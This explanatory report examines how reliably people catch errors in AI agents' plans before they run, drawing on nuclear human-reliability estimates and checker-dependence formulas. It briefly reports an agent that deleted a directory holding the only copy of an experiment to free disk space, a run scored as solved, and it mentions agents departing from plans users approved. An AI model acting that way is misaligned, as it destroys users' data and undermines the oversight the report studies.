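# How reliably people check long AI plans before they are carried out

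## What it means to check an AI plan before it runs

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending messages. Many agents can first write a plan, which lists the steps they intend to take, and wait for a person to agree to it. In plan review, the person reads the plan and then approves, changes or rejects it.

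Correcting a mistake before a plan runs takes only time. Once the plan is running, the mistake can do much more harm. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,518 agent runs, describes one that counted as solved even though the agent, after running out of disk space, cleared the largest directory it could find and destroyed the only copy of a long-running experiment.

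### Where approval sits

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, has a plan mode. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, the agent in this mode reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan. In most sessions, it cannot edit the source files until the user approves the plan. The user can also send the plan back with comments or rewrite it in a text editor. When users approve a plan, they choose between checking each edit by hand and switching to "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. Someone who picks auto mode may not look at the work again until it is finished. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes the same pattern, and Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a database product that limits the agent to read-only queries while it plans.

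Approving single actions during a run is separate from checking a plan beforehand. The person judges one operation at a time and may never see the whole list of steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of 21 production systems.

### A plan with three errors

Suppose that the owner of an online shop asks an agent to move the customer database to a new server on Saturday night. The agent is to carry over every account and every order since the shop opened in 2019, and to delete the old copy when the move is done. It proposes this:

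1. List the tables in the customer database on the old server.
2. Create a database with the same tables on the new server.
3. Put up a maintenance page so that customers cannot place orders.
4. Copy all customer accounts to the new server.
5. Copy all orders placed since 1 January 2021 to the new server.
6. Rebuild the search indexes on the new server.
7. Connect the website to the new server.
8. Place a test order and remove it again.
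9. Delete the customer database from the old server.
10. Compare the number of accounts and orders on the two servers.
11. Take down the maintenance page.
12. Email a summary to the owner.

The plan has three errors, although it reads well: no step makes a backup, steps 9 and 10 are in the wrong order, and the date in step 5 should be 2019. The errors make each other worse. If steps 9 and 10 were swapped, the comparison would expose the missing orders while the old copy still existed. As written, the old copy is gone by the time the agent makes the comparison, and there is no backup to restore, so two years of orders are lost.

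The example is invented but plausible. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical planning error in which an agent migrating a database drops the backup before the data transfer is complete.

### The kinds of error a plan can contain

There is no agreed list of the errors a plan can contain. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, note that no earlier work offers a full classification. For their experiment on plans for AI-assisted writing, they defined four kinds: missing, unnecessary, incorrect and misordered steps. A plan can also have a wrong or missing parameter, meaning a specific value such as an amount or a date. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, graded plans on a five-point scale and withheld the top mark from any plan that covered the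 whole task but had this kind of error. *DeepPlanning* (2026), a test of AI models on travel and shopping plans, found plans that met most requirements individually but failed as a whole, because the total went over budget or two bookings clashed.

| Kind of error | What it looks like in the database move |
|---|---|
| Missing step | No backup (in the plan above) |
| Unnecessary step | Resetting every customer's password, which nobody asked for |
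| Wrong step | Slowing the website down instead of closing it, so that orders keep arriving during the copy |
| Misordered steps | Deleting the old copy before the comparison (in the plan above) |
| Wrong detail | 2021 instead of 2019 (in the plan above) |
| Sound steps that conflict | The copy runs until 4 a.m., and another step cancels the old server's rental from 3 a.m. |

These errors call for different kinds of reading. To catch the wrong year, a reviewer has to compare step 5 with the original request. The swapped steps each look fine alone, so the reviewer has to consider them together. The missing backup doesn't appear in the plan at all, so a reviewer can judge every step correctly and still not notice the omission.

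*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models write complete plans for 1,109 tasks and used a language model to mark them. GPT-5 violated a stated instruction or constraint in 16.4% of its plans and made an error of logic, such as a bad order or a missing prerequisite, in 6.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 24.4% and 11.4%. Both models misunderstood the goal itself in at most 1% of cases. The typical flawed plan from these two models therefore pursued the right goal but broke an instruction or constraint, much like step 5. A reviewer who asks only whether such a plan makes sense will tend to approve it.

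### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the shop owner reads the twelve steps and spots the wrong year and the swapped steps, but overlooks the missing backup and objects to step 6, which was fine.

The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds, which here is two out of three, or 67%. The miss rate is the share the reviewer misses, here one out of three. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Nine of the twelve steps are sound (all but 5, 9 and 10), and the owner objected to one of them, so the false alarm rate is 11%. The same rate can apply to whole plans, so a reviewer who sends back five of 50 sound plans has a false alarm rate of 10%. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain an error, so if 30 of 100 plans contain one, it is 30%.

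Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors the plan contains, so experimenters usually plant the errors themselves, which are called seeded errors.

A related measure, the human error probability (HEP), is the basic unit of human reliability analysis (HRA), in which engineers estimate how often people fail at defined tasks. It is the number of errors made divided by the number of opportunities for that error. Xing and Chang (2018), in *Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data*, list observed rates from nuclear plant maintenance ranging from 1 in 7 for moving fuel assemblies with a handling machine, through 1 in 48 for removing a ground connection from a switchgear cabinet, to 1 in 888 for reassembling components. *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss* (2018) applies the same fraction to data storage and puts most values between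 0.001 and 0.1. A miss rate is itself an HEP, because the task is to notice errors and each error in the plan is one opportunity to fail.

Many published error figures lack a denominator. Xing and Chang give the example of an estimate that medical errors cause at least 250,000 deaths a year in the United States, which comes without a count of the tasks performed. Complaints about AI agents have the same gap. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' reports of failures and finds 117 about unexpected or needlessly complicated plans (1.8% of reports) and 763 about agents that departed from the expected course, for instance from a plan the user had agreed to (11.5%). These counts don't show that bad plans are rare, because nobody counted the plans and a user who overlooks an error in a plan won't report it at that stage. The second figure does suggest that even good plan review has a limit,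 since the agent may not follow the plan.

### Why a detection rate means little alone

A reviewer who rejects every plan has a detection rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%, and no work gets done.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 plans are flawed, and a reviewer tosses a coin to decide whether to reject each one. The reviewer will reject about 150 of the flawed plans, a detection rate of 50%, and about 350 of the 700 sound ones, which is also 50%. About 500 plans will get through, and about 70% of them will be sound, the same share as before the review. If a reviewer rejects flawed and sound plans at the same rate, the review doesn't raise the share of sound plans, however high the detection rate is.

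Good studies score checkers on both accepting correct work and rejecting flawed work. In a study by He and colleagues, participants earned credit for trusting a plan with the top mark and for distrusting any other. Three of the six tasks came with a correct plan and three with an imperfect one, so a participant who distrusted all six plans as they stood would have scored 50%. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes in agent runs. Averaging its success rates on correct and incorrect steps would have given 50% to a model that labelled every step as correct and caught no mistakes. They multiplied the two rates instead, so a checker that passes everything or rejects everything scores zero.

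### Three chances that are easy to confuse

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer has a 70% chance of finding any given error. Calling this person's review "70% reliable" could mean at least three things.

The chance of finding one particular error, say the missing backup, is 70% by assumption.

The chance of finding every error in a plan is lower than the chance *d* of finding each one. With *k* errors it is *dᵏ*, so for the three errors in the database move it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. A reviewer with a 90% chance per error would find all three 73% of the time, and one with a 50% chance only 12.5%. At 70% per error, the chance of finding at least one of the three is 97%, because the chance of missing them all is only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. A reviewer is therefore likely to send back a plan with several errors, but much less likely to find all of them. If the agent repairs only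 what the owner pointed out and the owner then approves, the plan that runs still contains at least one of the original errors about two times in three.

This arithmetic treats each find as independent of the others, which is probably wrong, because a tired reader is likely to miss several errors at once. This clustering raises the chance of finding all three errors from 34% towards 70%, and lowers the chance of finding at least one from 97% towards 70%.

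The chance that an approved plan is sound depends on something the reviewer does not control, namely how many of the incoming plans were flawed. Take a reviewer who rejects 70% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones, and give this person 1,000 plans:

| Plans with an error | Flawed plans approved | Sound plans approved | Share of approved plans that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 855 | 98% |
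| 30% | 90 | 630 | 88% |
| 60% | 180 | 360 | 67% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. If a firm reports that 98% of the plans it approved were sound, readers can't tell from that figure alone whether it has careful reviewers or just a good agent.

The middle row is a reasonable guess for real plans, at least for models from 2025. In tests by Sun and colleagues, 25.5% of GPT-5's complete plans and 35.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were flawed. Newer models probably do better on the same tasks. But the share of flawed plans also depends on the test conditions. On a subset of the tasks, GPT-5's share rose from about 23% to 45% when the researchers added irrelevant tools to its options.

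The chance that a plan contains an error also rises with its length. Rahman and colleagues found that after a correct step, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. If those rates held at every step, 31% and 48% of twelve-step runs would contain at least one error, as would 60% and 80% of thirty-step runs. These rates are for steps that agents carried out, and the rates for steps in a written plan may differ. Errors also accumulate in human work. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) estimates that people get 1% to 5% of spreadsheet cells wrong, which gives a chain of 25 cells a 22% to 72% chance of containing an error. In *DeepPlanning*, only 35.0% of the best model's travel plans were fully correct, although the model scored high on individual requirements.

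### What kinds of evidence exist

No study has yet measured how well people find errors across AI plans of widely varying length. Ghosh and colleagues came close by asking real readers to check plans with seeded errors, but every plan in their main tasks had six steps and none had more than one error. Their results therefore don't show how well people check longer plans or how often they find all of several errors. A study by He and colleagues used tasks with more than ten steps, counting sub-steps, and varied how much users took part, but did not test the effect of length. Related studies ask people to check what an agent has already done. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, for example, participants missed small but impactful errors in a long display of an agent's steps.

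*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. But the coding and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues collected averaged around 30 steps, and the longest reached 200.

Evidence on longer plans has to come from other work. Handbooks for human reliability analysis (HRA), especially the one for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), give probabilities that a person will skip a step or miss someone else's mistake. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, trace THERP's numbers to reactor control rooms, bomb-building, chemical processing and expert estimates, so the numbers are good only to an order of magnitude. Studies of double-checking in hospitals measure what a second person adds in real work. Inspection experiments can deliberately vary length,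 pace and the rarity of errors, but the items inspected are not AI plans. Logs of agents in use come from the right setting and record how often people approve, edit or refuse plans, but researchers cannot calculate a detection rate from them without establishing which of the approved plans were flawed.

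## Handbook estimates of skipped steps and missed errors

Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, began quantifying human mistakes in the early 1960s. Swain (1963) described a way to estimate how far such mistakes degrade a system of people and machines, and the approach grew into THERP. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out THERP in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the final version followed in 1983. The two tables that look useful for plan review cover skipped steps and missed mistakes.

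### How THERP builds an estimate

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) has the analyst first visit the plant, talk through the task with the people who do it, split it into steps and list the likely mistakes at each step. Each mistake is either an omission (the person skips the step) or a commission (the person does it wrongly, for instance by turning the wrong switch). The analyst then looks up a human error probability (HEP) for each mistake, adjusts it for the working conditions, and allows for dependence, the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely. Finally, the analyst considers recovery, meaning whether somebody would notice the mistake in time to correct it.

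One of Bell and Swain's examples follows an operator who has to leave the control room after a small leak of reactor coolant. Four omissions could make the job fail. The supervisor may forget to order it, and the operator may forget to check a valve in a stairwell, to open the valves at the pump rooms, or to isolate those rooms. Each omission has an HEP of 0.01, so the chance that nobody forgets anything is 0.99⁴, or 96%. They then double all four values because an emergency is stressful, and double the operator's three again because the operator has to wear protective clothing. The chance of no omissions falls to 0.98 × 0.96³, or 87%. These conditions raise the risk of failure from 4% to 13%, before any allowance for dependence or recovery.

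A checker enters the calculation as a recovery factor. If an operator skips a step once in 100 times and a checker overlooks one skipped step in ten, the step is both skipped and overlooked once in 1,000 times (0.01 × 0.1). This multiplication is correct only if the cause of the skip doesn't also affect the check.

The analyst must also decide what counts as one step. When a single instruction names four switches, Bell and Swain count one possible omission, because the operator will either remember the whole instruction or forget it. In a badly laid-out room, though, they add a separate chance of picking the wrong switch for each of the four. Similarly, in an AI plan, "Copy all orders placed since 1 January 2021 to the new server" is one step to skip but contains at least three details that could be wrong: the records, the start date and the destination.

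### Where the numbers came from

Swain (1978), in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, called the figures "derived" and "generic", which is a fair description. Besides the sources that Kelly and Boring name, the 1980 draft lists plant simulators, field studies and experiments on artificial tasks. Records from nuclear plants were scarce. According to Bell and Swain, most of the estimates extrapolate from tasks elsewhere that called for similar behaviour. Experts used their judgement to apply the results to reactors.

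Most of the handbook's human error probabilities (HEPs) come with an error factor. The HEP is the median of a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail towards high values. Dividing the HEP by the error factor gives the 5th percentile, and multiplying it by the error factor gives the 95th. An HEP of 0.01 with an error factor of 3 therefore represents a range from about 0.003 to 0.03. The range allows for differences between people, plants and situations. Its width is a judgement, so it is not a statistical confidence interval.

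The long tail also pulls the average above the median. For a lognormal curve, the average is the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is ln(error factor)/1.645. The average is therefore 25% above the median at an error factor of 3 and 61% above it at 5. Using the medians to forecast how many mistakes will be missed over a year will give too low a number.

According to Bell and Swain, the values also assume licensed, qualified staff who have held their present position for at least six months and work in normal conditions, with adequate light and without unusual stress or too much noise. The analyst has to adjust the figures for other staff or conditions, and Bell and Swain admit that deciding whether a plant is "normal" is highly subjective.

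### Skipping a step

The 1983 table on omissions sorts written procedures by length and by whether the user ticks off each item. The values usually quoted from it are chances per item, all with an error factor of 3:

| Procedure | Up to 10 items | More than 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| With check-off, properly used | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Without check-off | 0.003 | 0.01 |

People are roughly three times as likely to skip a given item on a long list as on a short one, and not checking items off also roughly triples the chance. They are therefore about as likely to skip a given item on a long list with check-offs as on a short list without them.

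Bell and Swain use the bottom right value, 0.01, for omissions in their control-room example. They treat the procedure as a long list because the operator has to work through all of it, even though fewer than ten of its steps matter to their analysis.

The table has only two categories of list length. It gives the same chance of skipping each item for a list of 11 items as for a list of 200, so it can't show whether people become less reliable as a list goes on. The chance of skipping at least one item still rises with length because there are more items to skip. Someone carrying out the twelve steps of the database move by hand, without ticking them off, would have an 11% chance of skipping at least one. For thirty steps, the chance would be 26%.

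A later method puts the weight on layout instead. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body that American power companies fund, brought out its cause-based decision tree method in 1992. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, cover it alongside THERP in their course for the NRC. To estimate the chance that someone overlooks a step in a procedure, the analyst answers a short series of questions:

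- Is the instruction a numbered step of its own, or does it sit inside a paragraph or a note?
- Is the reader following one procedure or several at once?
- Does the step stand out visually from the ones around it?
- Do readers use place-keeping aids, such as marking off finished steps?

The values usually quoted for this tree run from 0.001, when every answer is favourable, to 0.1, when an instruction is hidden in the text. These are also expert estimates, but if they are even roughly right, the way a procedure looks on the page can change the risk a hundredfold, compared with a threefold difference between THERP's two lengths.

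### Missing somebody else's mistake

The table on checkers is closer to plan review. The usual values from the 1983 edition have an error factor of 5, which gives the ranges below. The right-hand column is an analogy with the database move and is not from the *Handbook*.

| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error | Range | Counterpart in plan review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, with written materials | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 | Reading the plan with the original request alongside |
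| Routine, without written materials | 0.2 | 0.04 to 1 | Reading the plan and relying on memory of the request |
| One-off, with something to alert the checker | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.25 | Reading it after hearing that the agent often gets dates wrong |
| Active, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.05 | Counting the orders that step 5 would copy |
| Second checker on a routine task | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 | A colleague reading the plan after the owner |

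(For the second checker, multiplying by 5 gives 2.5, which is impossible for a probability, so the range stops at 1.)

By these estimates, people are much worse at checking work than at doing it. An operator who follows a long list without checking off items skips one in 100, but the person who checks that operator's work misses one mistake in ten. According to the table, the best way to improve the check is to have the checker do something beyond reading. For example, someone who only reads step 5 of the database plan may well accept the year 2021, but counting the orders that the step would copy and comparing the total with the number on the old server would immediately show that two years are missing.

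The width of the ranges matters more here than in the omission table. An HEP of 0.1 with an error factor of 5 covers checkers who catch anywhere from half to 98% of mistakes. The values also leave out false alarms, because a THERP analyst wants to know which mistakes get through to the reactor, and querying sound work takes time but does not damage the plant. When an AI agent asks for approval many times a day, needless rejections are a large part of the harm from checking errors.

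### How well the predictions match observed error rates

*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reviewed attempts to test THERP and other methods. The results are mixed, and they depend a good deal on whether the test compared analysts' estimates with real outcomes or with each other.

Barry Kirwan ran the most encouraging test. He asked 30 analysts to estimate 30 human error rates that were already known, all but one from observation in plants or simulators. Ten analysts used each of three methods, including THERP. On average, 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true rate. The analysts were poor judges of their own accuracy, and were about as likely to be overconfident as underconfident. Kirwan left out tasks in which people must reason from knowledge instead of following a rule. Even so, the analysts who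 used THERP had trouble treating cognitive and diagnostic tasks consistently.

In an experiment by Bernhard Zimolong, 48 people ran a simulated factory and had to shut machines down for maintenance before they broke. They failed 2.9% of the time. THERP gave an estimate of 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on how strongly the analyst adjusted for conditions. Those overall estimates are close, but the analyst could not use THERP to produce a separate estimate for each of the experiment's twelve combinations of motivation, workload and information load. Boring and colleagues note that the definition of error was also debatable, because participants had some incentive to delay the shutdown and finish more parts.

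Agreement between analysts was much worse. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 15 teams assess the same tasks at a German reactor, and at first they divided the work up so differently that nobody could compare the results. The organisers then had the teams assess one precisely defined failure, in which staff do not notice that a side port on a valve has failed to close. Noticing the open port is a detection task, like plan review. The teams' estimates moved closer together but still differed considerably. Some teams used different THERP tables, and others picked different rows of the same table. Even so, teams agreed more when using THERP than when using the other methods.

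There is less evidence from simulators than one would expect for a method this old. Kirwan's cases resembled maintenance work, and Boring and colleagues caution that little can be learned from them about how a control-room crew handles an accident. Their review prepared for a direct test that would compare analysts' predictions with the behaviour of crews in the Halden simulator in Norway. Checking a human error probability of 0.001 this way would take well over 1,000 runs of the same scenario, and no plant can spare its crews for that long.

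Accuracy within a factor of ten makes THERP's estimates useful for rare slips such as skipped steps, but nearly worthless for checkers. If the estimated rate of a slip is 1 in 1,000, the true rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and an engineer knows that the slip is rare. If a checker's estimated chance of missing an error is 0.1, the true chance is between 0.01 and 1, so the checker might catch 99% of errors or none. Even in their draft, Swain and Guttmann made modest claims for the figures, describing them as adequate for judging the relative merits of different arrangements within a plant and for "gross comparisons among plants".

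### What newer methods change

NRC staff now mostly have tools other than the handbook. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) allows analysts to estimate the probability of a human error with SPAR-H, a simplified method built around multipliers, or with IDHEAS-ECA, which the agency documented in 2022. Xing and Chang's rates for maintenance errors range from 1 in 7 to 1 in 888, a variation that a single value such as 0.01 hides. Their rates are part of an effort to base the IDHEAS methods on a broader set of observed data.

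SPAR-H separates diagnosis (working out what is going on and what to do) from action. In the worksheets that Boring and Gertman use, the analyst starts from error probabilities of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, then multiplies them by factors for eight conditions, including time, stress, complexity and experience. Low experience multiplies the diagnosis value by 10 but the action value by only 3, because the method's developers thought inexperience harms diagnosis more than action. High complexity multiplies either value by 5.

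IDHEAS-ECA divides human performance into five functions that can each fail on their own: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. The omission table in THERP mostly covers carrying out actions, whereas someone reviewing a plan has to detect, understand and decide but doesn't carry out anything.

The newer method also treats running out of time as a separate way to fail. The analyst estimates the chance *P*c that the person thinks or acts wrongly and the chance *P*t that time runs out, then calculates the overall chance of failure as 1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t). A reviewer with a 10% chance of misjudging an error and a 20% chance of not getting to it before having to approve the plan would miss it 28% of the time. People can also make mistakes when they have plenty of time. The NRC gives the example of the 1979 accident at Three Mile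 Island, where operators had many hours.

None of this is a measured miss rate for reading a plan. The NRC expects most human error probabilities for operators' actions after an accident has begun to lie between 0.0001 and 0.1, so the old checker values, which assume that a checker misses 10% or 20% of errors, are at or above the top of that range.

### Carrying the numbers over to AI plans

The threefold increase for long lists is the estimate that applies least well to checking plans, because it describes people who carry out steps and forget some. In the 1980 draft, the title of the corresponding table restricts it to "nonpassive tasks". Swain and Guttmann have a separate table for passive tasks such as walking round a plant and looking for anything out of place, which is much more like reading a plan.

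The figure could still represent the chance that a reviewer skips a line of a plan altogether, but skipping would then have little effect on the share of errors missed. A reviewer who misses 10% of the errors in the lines they read would miss 10.3% overall (1 − 0.997 × 0.9) if they skipped 0.3% of lines in a short plan, and 10.9% if they skipped 1% of lines in a long one. If people do miss many more errors in long plans, the reason must be something the table leaves out, such as fatigue, skimming, or the difficulty of holding thirty steps in mind at once.

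Layout could matter more. The same reviewer's miss rate would rise to 19% with the decision tree's top value of 0.1 for an instruction buried in a paragraph. This is only an analogy, since the tree also concerns people following a procedure rather than checking a plan, but it suggests that a plan with one action per line is safer to approve than the same plan in prose.

The checker values carry over better, but only for some kinds of error. A person who checks a valve knows that it should be open or can look it up on a sheet of paper. The owner can check the year in the database plan in the same way, so defensible starting points for the probability of missing the wrong year are 0.1 with the request alongside and 0.2 without it. The values don't carry over to the missing backup or the swapped steps, because the owner has to know independently that a careful engineer would make a backup first,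 and has to think through what happens after step 9 to notice the swap.

The *Handbook* is of little help with errors that call for this sort of reasoning. Most of its values concern actions that follow rules, and Bell and Swain say there was relatively little information on mistakes of interpretation or decision. Nearly a decade later, Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) observed in *INTENT* that risk assessments still ordinarily left out errors of decision, partly because analysts found them hard to foresee and partly because no method existed for estimating their probability from the available data.

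Lack of expertise is another reason to expect higher miss rates. THERP's checkers are licensed staff who know their plant. The owner of an online shop may never have moved a database, and people often turn to an agent because they can't do the job themselves. As a rough guide to the effect, SPAR-H raises its starting error probability for diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.1 for someone with little experience, and to 0.5 if the plan is also highly complex. The NRC warns analysts not to count the same weakness twice, and the 0.5 may do so, since a plan can seem complex only because the reader doesn't know the field. A miss rate between 0.1 and 0.5 is therefore a reasonable guess for errors that take domain knowledge to see, but it is an extrapolation from expert estimates about reactors.

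However, flawed AI plans are common, which may lower the rate at which reviewers miss errors. In a plant where operators skip one step in 100, a checker goes through a lot of correct work for each mistake, and the 1980 draft includes a curve for how vigilance declines in passive tasks where signals are rare. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, roughly a quarter to a third of complete plans were flawed. A reviewer who keeps finding errors has more reason to stay alert, though this advantage will shrink as agents improve.

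Rereading the plan will probably help less than one would expect. In Swain and Guttmann's table for daily rounds, a person who misses an out-of-place item becomes less likely to notice it on each successive day. An owner who overlooks the missing backup in the first draft of a plan will probably overlook it in the revised draft too, especially after concentrating on the corrections.

The 0.1 for a routine check with written materials is probably too optimistic for plan review, perhaps slightly for wrong details and badly for missing steps. The ranking of the values is more trustworthy than their size. Analysts who disagree about whether a checker misses 5% or 30% of errors can still agree that a written reference helps and that an active test helps more. But the 0.01 for active checks applies only to errors that the test can reveal, so counting orders would reveal the wrong year but not the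 missing backup.

The 0.5 for a second checker is cruder than the other values because it has to allow for everything that two people reading the same plan have in common. Bell and Swain tell analysts to discard any *Handbook* value when they can find better data on the task.

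## Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Suppose the shop owner asks a colleague to read the database plan too, and each of them alone misses 10% of errors. Together they would miss only 1% (10% of 10%) if the colleague were as good at finding the errors the owner missed as at finding errors in general, but usually the colleague is worse. If neither of them has ever moved a database, both will probably overlook the missing backup. They also read the same text, in which the year 2021 looks as natural to the colleague as to the owner. And a colleague who knows that the owner has already checked the plan may read it less carefully.

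THERP treats all of this as dependence. In the 1980 draft that the NRC published, Swain and Guttmann consider one person checking another's work. An analyst may multiply the two error rates only if there is complete independence, which they call "most unusual".

### The five levels

Dependence can have any strength, but THERP reduces it to five levels. Each formula gives the chance that the second reviewer misses an error that the first has missed, where *k* is the second reviewer's miss rate when working alone. The figures assume that every reviewer has a miss rate of 0.1 when working alone.

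| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer misses what the first missed | Both miss | A third misses too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% | 0.2% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 55% | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five are versions of one formula, *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *a* is the degree of dependence (0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1) and *k* is the second reviewer's usual miss rate. One way to read it is that in a share *a* of cases the first miss makes the second inevitable, and in the rest the second reviewer does as well as usual. Suppose the owner missed 100 errors and dependence is high (*a* = 1/2). The colleague misses 50 of them because of the dependence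 and 10% of the other 50, for a total of 55.

When dependence is high, reducing it helps more than choosing a better second reviewer. An expert who misses only 1% of errors when working alone would still miss 50.5% of what the owner missed, compared with 55% for the colleague. Keeping the colleague and reducing the dependence from high to low lowers that figure to 14.5%. The *Handbook*'s flat value of 0.5 for a second checker is about what the high-dependence formula gives for any good checker.

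### What a third reviewer adds

The last column of the table follows THERP's rule for longer chains, in which the third person's chance of failure depends only on the second person's result. Swain and Guttmann concede that ignoring the first person is not entirely valid, but they think the basic error rates are too uncertain to justify a more precise rule.

For reviewers, this shortcut is probably too optimistic, because an error that two people have missed is more likely to be one that nobody in the group can see. Suppose a plan archive contains 1,000 errors, 53 of them are invisible to everyone on the team, and each reviewer independently misses 5% of the rest. One reviewer then misses about 100 and two miss about 55, as in the high-dependence row. But three miss about 53, where the table's rule predicts 30, so the third reviewer finds about two more errors instead of 25.

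The 1983 checker table, in the version usually quoted, gives no credit for more than two checkers. An example in the draft similarly gives no credit for a third chance to notice a mistake. A technician sets up test equipment wrongly once in 100 times and then uses it to check three instruments. When the first seems to need adjusting, the technician adjusts it. When the second does too, nine technicians in ten become suspicious and discover the mistake. Swain and Guttmann assume that the tenth will adjust the third instrument without suspicion, so the chance of getting all three wrong is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

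They expect even less of supervisors. If an operator forgets an instruction to reopen a valve, they estimate a 0.9 chance that the supervisor won't find out, because supervisors rarely check something that almost always gets done. The operator forgets once in 1,000 times, so the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.9, which rounds to 0.001. They therefore leave the supervisor out of the calculation. A manager who signs off plans that the team has already approved is in much the same position.

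### What makes two checks dependent

Analysts have no fixed rule for choosing a level. According to the draft's guidelines, dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time or space, serve the same function, or involve people with similar training, status and responsibilities. An analyst unsure between two levels should pick the higher one.

Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. If someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same direction, the dependence between the two attempts is high. If they add in the opposite direction the second time, it is low but not zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. After 24 hours the person will have forgotten the sums, so the two additions are practically independent. If an instruction on the form is ambiguous, however, the person will tend to read it the same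 way the next day, and the dependence is high or complete.

The example also has a firm of tax preparers that depends completely on the customer's record of expenses. If that record is false but believable, the firm cannot catch the mistake, however good its accountants are. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary of the request has the same problem. If the summary says that the owner wants orders from 2021 onwards, step 5 looks correct to this reviewer.

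The US Department of Energy (DOE) has turned similar ideas into working instructions for its nuclear and other facilities. DOE's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) considers verifiers independent if they have not been influenced by observing the work or taking part in it. It recommends separating the verification from the work in time and distance. A verifier who stands beside an operator and watches them read the procedure, check the label, move the valve and tick the item off will naturally assume that everything is right, even if the operator misread the label. A verifier who arrives later and goes through the procedure personally, label by label, is likely to notice the mistake.

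Some jobs can't be left for a separate check afterwards. Setting a partly open valve may require someone to watch, and connecting a temporary wire in the wrong place could shut down critical equipment before anybody came to check. For these cases DOE uses concurrent dual verification, in which two people independently identify the component and agree on the action, then the verifier watches the other carry it out. Plan review also has to come before the action, but reviewers are easier to separate than valve verifiers because they can read a written plan in different rooms at different times. The guidance also expects verifiers to be trained on the specific system they check, and two employees of an online shop would not have that training.

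The EU AI Act requires a two-person check for one use of AI, but not for AI plans in general. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match from a high-risk remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and set this rule to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for such systems until as late as 2 December 2027, so whether the rule binds anyone yet depends on that postponement. Checking separately makes the two reviews somewhat independent, but both people start from the match that the system proposed, and the rule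 does not stop the second from knowing what the first decided.

### How well founded the levels are

The values of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 are judgements. Yang and Park note that these numbers never had a documented technical basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades even though the *Handbook* recommended revising them. According to the 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann tried spacing the levels at roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of the way to complete dependence, but the jump from zero to low was far too large. A logarithmic scale gave error rates too low to believe. The present values gave believable answers, and the draft calls them interim.

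Yang and Park have begun to replace them with measurements. They used records of student operators raising a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power, and counted how often a student who failed one action also failed a later one. In eight example pairs, they estimated the degree of dependence at between 20% and 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. This is only weak evidence against second reviewers. Each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures, and the same student performed both actions, so nobody was checking anyone else's work. The calculation also assumes that *k*, the chance of failing the later action without dependence, is only 1 in 1,000. The students failed the earlier actions in 6% to 33% of trials. If they were generally prone to mistakes, *k* should be higher, and it would explain some of the apparent dependence. For the weakest pair, raising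 *k* to 0.1 cuts the estimate from 20% to 11%.

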